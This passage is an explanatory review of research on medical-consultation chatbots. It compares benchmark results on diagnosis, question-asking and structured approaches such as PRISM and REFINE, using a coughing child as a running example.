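DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled every sample three times, and the researchers kept only the samples on which all three labels agreed. This makes the labels consistent, but a model can make the same mistake three times. The filter may also have removed many of the confusing moments when patients changed the subject, which PRISM was designed for. No outside clinicians checked the labels, because privacy rules and agreements with the platform restricted access to the consultations.

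DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched its own labels only 53.7% of the time when it was tested as a competitor. It could presumably read the doctor's question when it labelled a turn, but had to predict that question when it competed. A low score here therefore partly reflects failure to guess what one doctor did next, which another doctor might also have failed to do.

When Lu and colleagues gave the ten other systems the true stage, the systems' questions became closer to the doctor's in both wording and meaning. Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, rose by an average of 10.75 points. This is good evidence that providing the true stage helps models, even GPT-6 Astra, predict the doctor's question, but a working chatbot would have to estimate the stage.

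A chatbot's similarity to a doctor's wording doesn't show that patients benefit. If the doctor in the record overlooked a child's rash and asked about sleep, a model scored on similarity would lose points for asking whether the rash faded under pressure. In the researchers' own collection of 5,000 online consultations, doctors left more than a quarter of patients' initiatives without a direct response, so such cases may be common.

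### Whether better models make structure unnecessary

A strong general model can respond to the parent's rash and the question about antibiotics in one message, without having to reopen a stage. As models improve, explicit structure might therefore have drawbacks but no benefits. AMIE, which had no fixed list of questions, already completed 100 conversations with real patients in the Boston clinic study.

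Direct comparisons give this view some support. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial chatbot that combines language models with task-specific instructions, cooperating agents and a record of the consultation. In 150 simulated consultations in Polish, Doctorina's leading diagnosis was correct 82.0% of the time. Kimi K3, working alone, reached 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 reached 74.0% but scored slightly higher than Doctorina on its plans for tests and treatment. Against a second run of Doctorina, Claude Opus 5's lead on treatment grew to about eight points out of 100.

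Doctorina's structured system did little better than the best general models, even in a study by its own developers. The study can't isolate the effect of the structure, because Doctorina's underlying models may have been weaker or stronger than the models it was compared with. All the patients were also simulated.

In *KlinikeBench*, Fang and colleagues assessed the models' process as well as their diagnoses. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a list of topics the model had to ask about and actions it had to take, such as ordering a test. The table shows five of the 31 models.

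| Model | Correct diagnosis | Required topics covered | All required actions taken | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% | 90.8% | 36.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 3.9% |

Recent models are much better than GPT-4o, but the newest ones don't cover more required topics than their predecessors. The low figures in the last column mostly reflect missed actions, which matter less for a chatbot that only talks to parents. Still, if a model covers 90% of topics and omissions are independent, it misses at least one of four topics in about a third of consultations. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a topic counted as missed if the model didn't ask about it, even when the patient had volunteered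 the answer.

Other studies suggest that skill in diagnosis and in asking questions improve separately. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026), GPT-5 made relatively good diagnoses after collecting relatively few of the relevant facts, while the older Qwen2.5 models collected more and diagnosed worse. Larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed better than smaller ones but were hardly more thorough. Zhan and colleagues tested 15 mostly older models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points when they had to request the facts themselves. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss shrank from 13.9 points at 8 billion parameters to 11.1 points at 32 billion, a rate at which size alone would close the gap very slowly.

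### Why general models miss facts

General models often stop asking too early. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models usually recognised that a logic problem lacked information but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. In a separate test using decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks, models were more accurate when they asked in the right order, even compared with conversations where they eventually collected every necessary fact. A planned order therefore has value, which a chatbot would lose if it only followed the parent from topic to topic.

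Chatbots also tend to pursue a single explanation. In tests with *CLIMB*, Kesmen and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 kept asking about the disease suggested by the first symptoms. It found a second disease mainly when a symptom already mentioned pointed to it, and further questioning added mostly wrong diagnoses. With the coughing child, the model might never ask about a rash, but it could use that information well if the parent mentioned it. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu and colleagues report that nearly all of the 12 models failed to follow up uncertain replies in more than 90% of consultations.

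In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested whether models fail to recognise useful facts or fail to look for them. The main experiment used 181 cases that DeepSeek V3.2, an older model, had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. When the model had to request facts one at a time, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. When it first read the whole record, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts, those facts led to the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases. The model could recognise useful facts after reading the whole record but often didn't request them when it had to ask.

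Better questions could not close all of this gap, because nobody can know the answers before asking. The simulator also caused some of the failures. In one case, a man had torn a finger tendon while pulling on a jersey. The model asked about an injury, but the program that matched requests to the record returned nothing, although the record contained the cause. When the model requested a blood count, it received a blood pressure reading. In a broader comparison, newer models showed a similar but smaller loss. GPT-5.5 fell from 96.4% with the complete record to 75.3% when it had to ask.

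### Which kinds of structure help

Ling replaced DeepSeek V3.2's free questions with a menu of 103 topics in 120 of the cases, but this did not improve accuracy, which was 31.7% after three requests either way. The model also requested facts it already had more often with the menu, in 335 of 720 requests compared with 190 without it. PRISM avoids some of this repetition by removing each target from its list after asking about it, so its record of past questions may matter more than its menu.

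Instructions can improve the order of a consultation without ensuring that the model gets the important facts. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models on four cases where the patient's concern was not yet clearly defined. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, models without special instructions gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. An instruction about first contact with patients reduced this to zero, but the models still didn't reliably obtain the decisive facts.

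A more promising approach lets the conversation run freely and checks for missing information before ending it. Long and colleagues built a system called REFINE, in which one component talks to the patient until it rates the information as sufficient. A second component organises the findings, a third proposes a diagnosis, and a fourth checks whether the findings support it. If they don't, the fourth component lists what is missing and the conversation resumes. In a test on 200 cases, Ling found that REFINE collected 17.9 percentage points more of the relevant facts than the same model did when asking questions freely, and that its diagnostic accuracy was 14.5 points higher.

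With the coughing child, such a system could deal with the rash and the antibiotics first, then find that it still had no information about his breathing. A clinic could add its own required questions to the final check. But the check runs only when the first component is ready to stop, so the system would need a separate alarm to catch an emergency earlier. A language model decides what is missing, and it may accept a vague reply about breathing as an answer. REFINE's simulated patients gave at most two facts per reply, and only in response to a question, so these tests don't show how well REFINE handles a parent who changes the subject.
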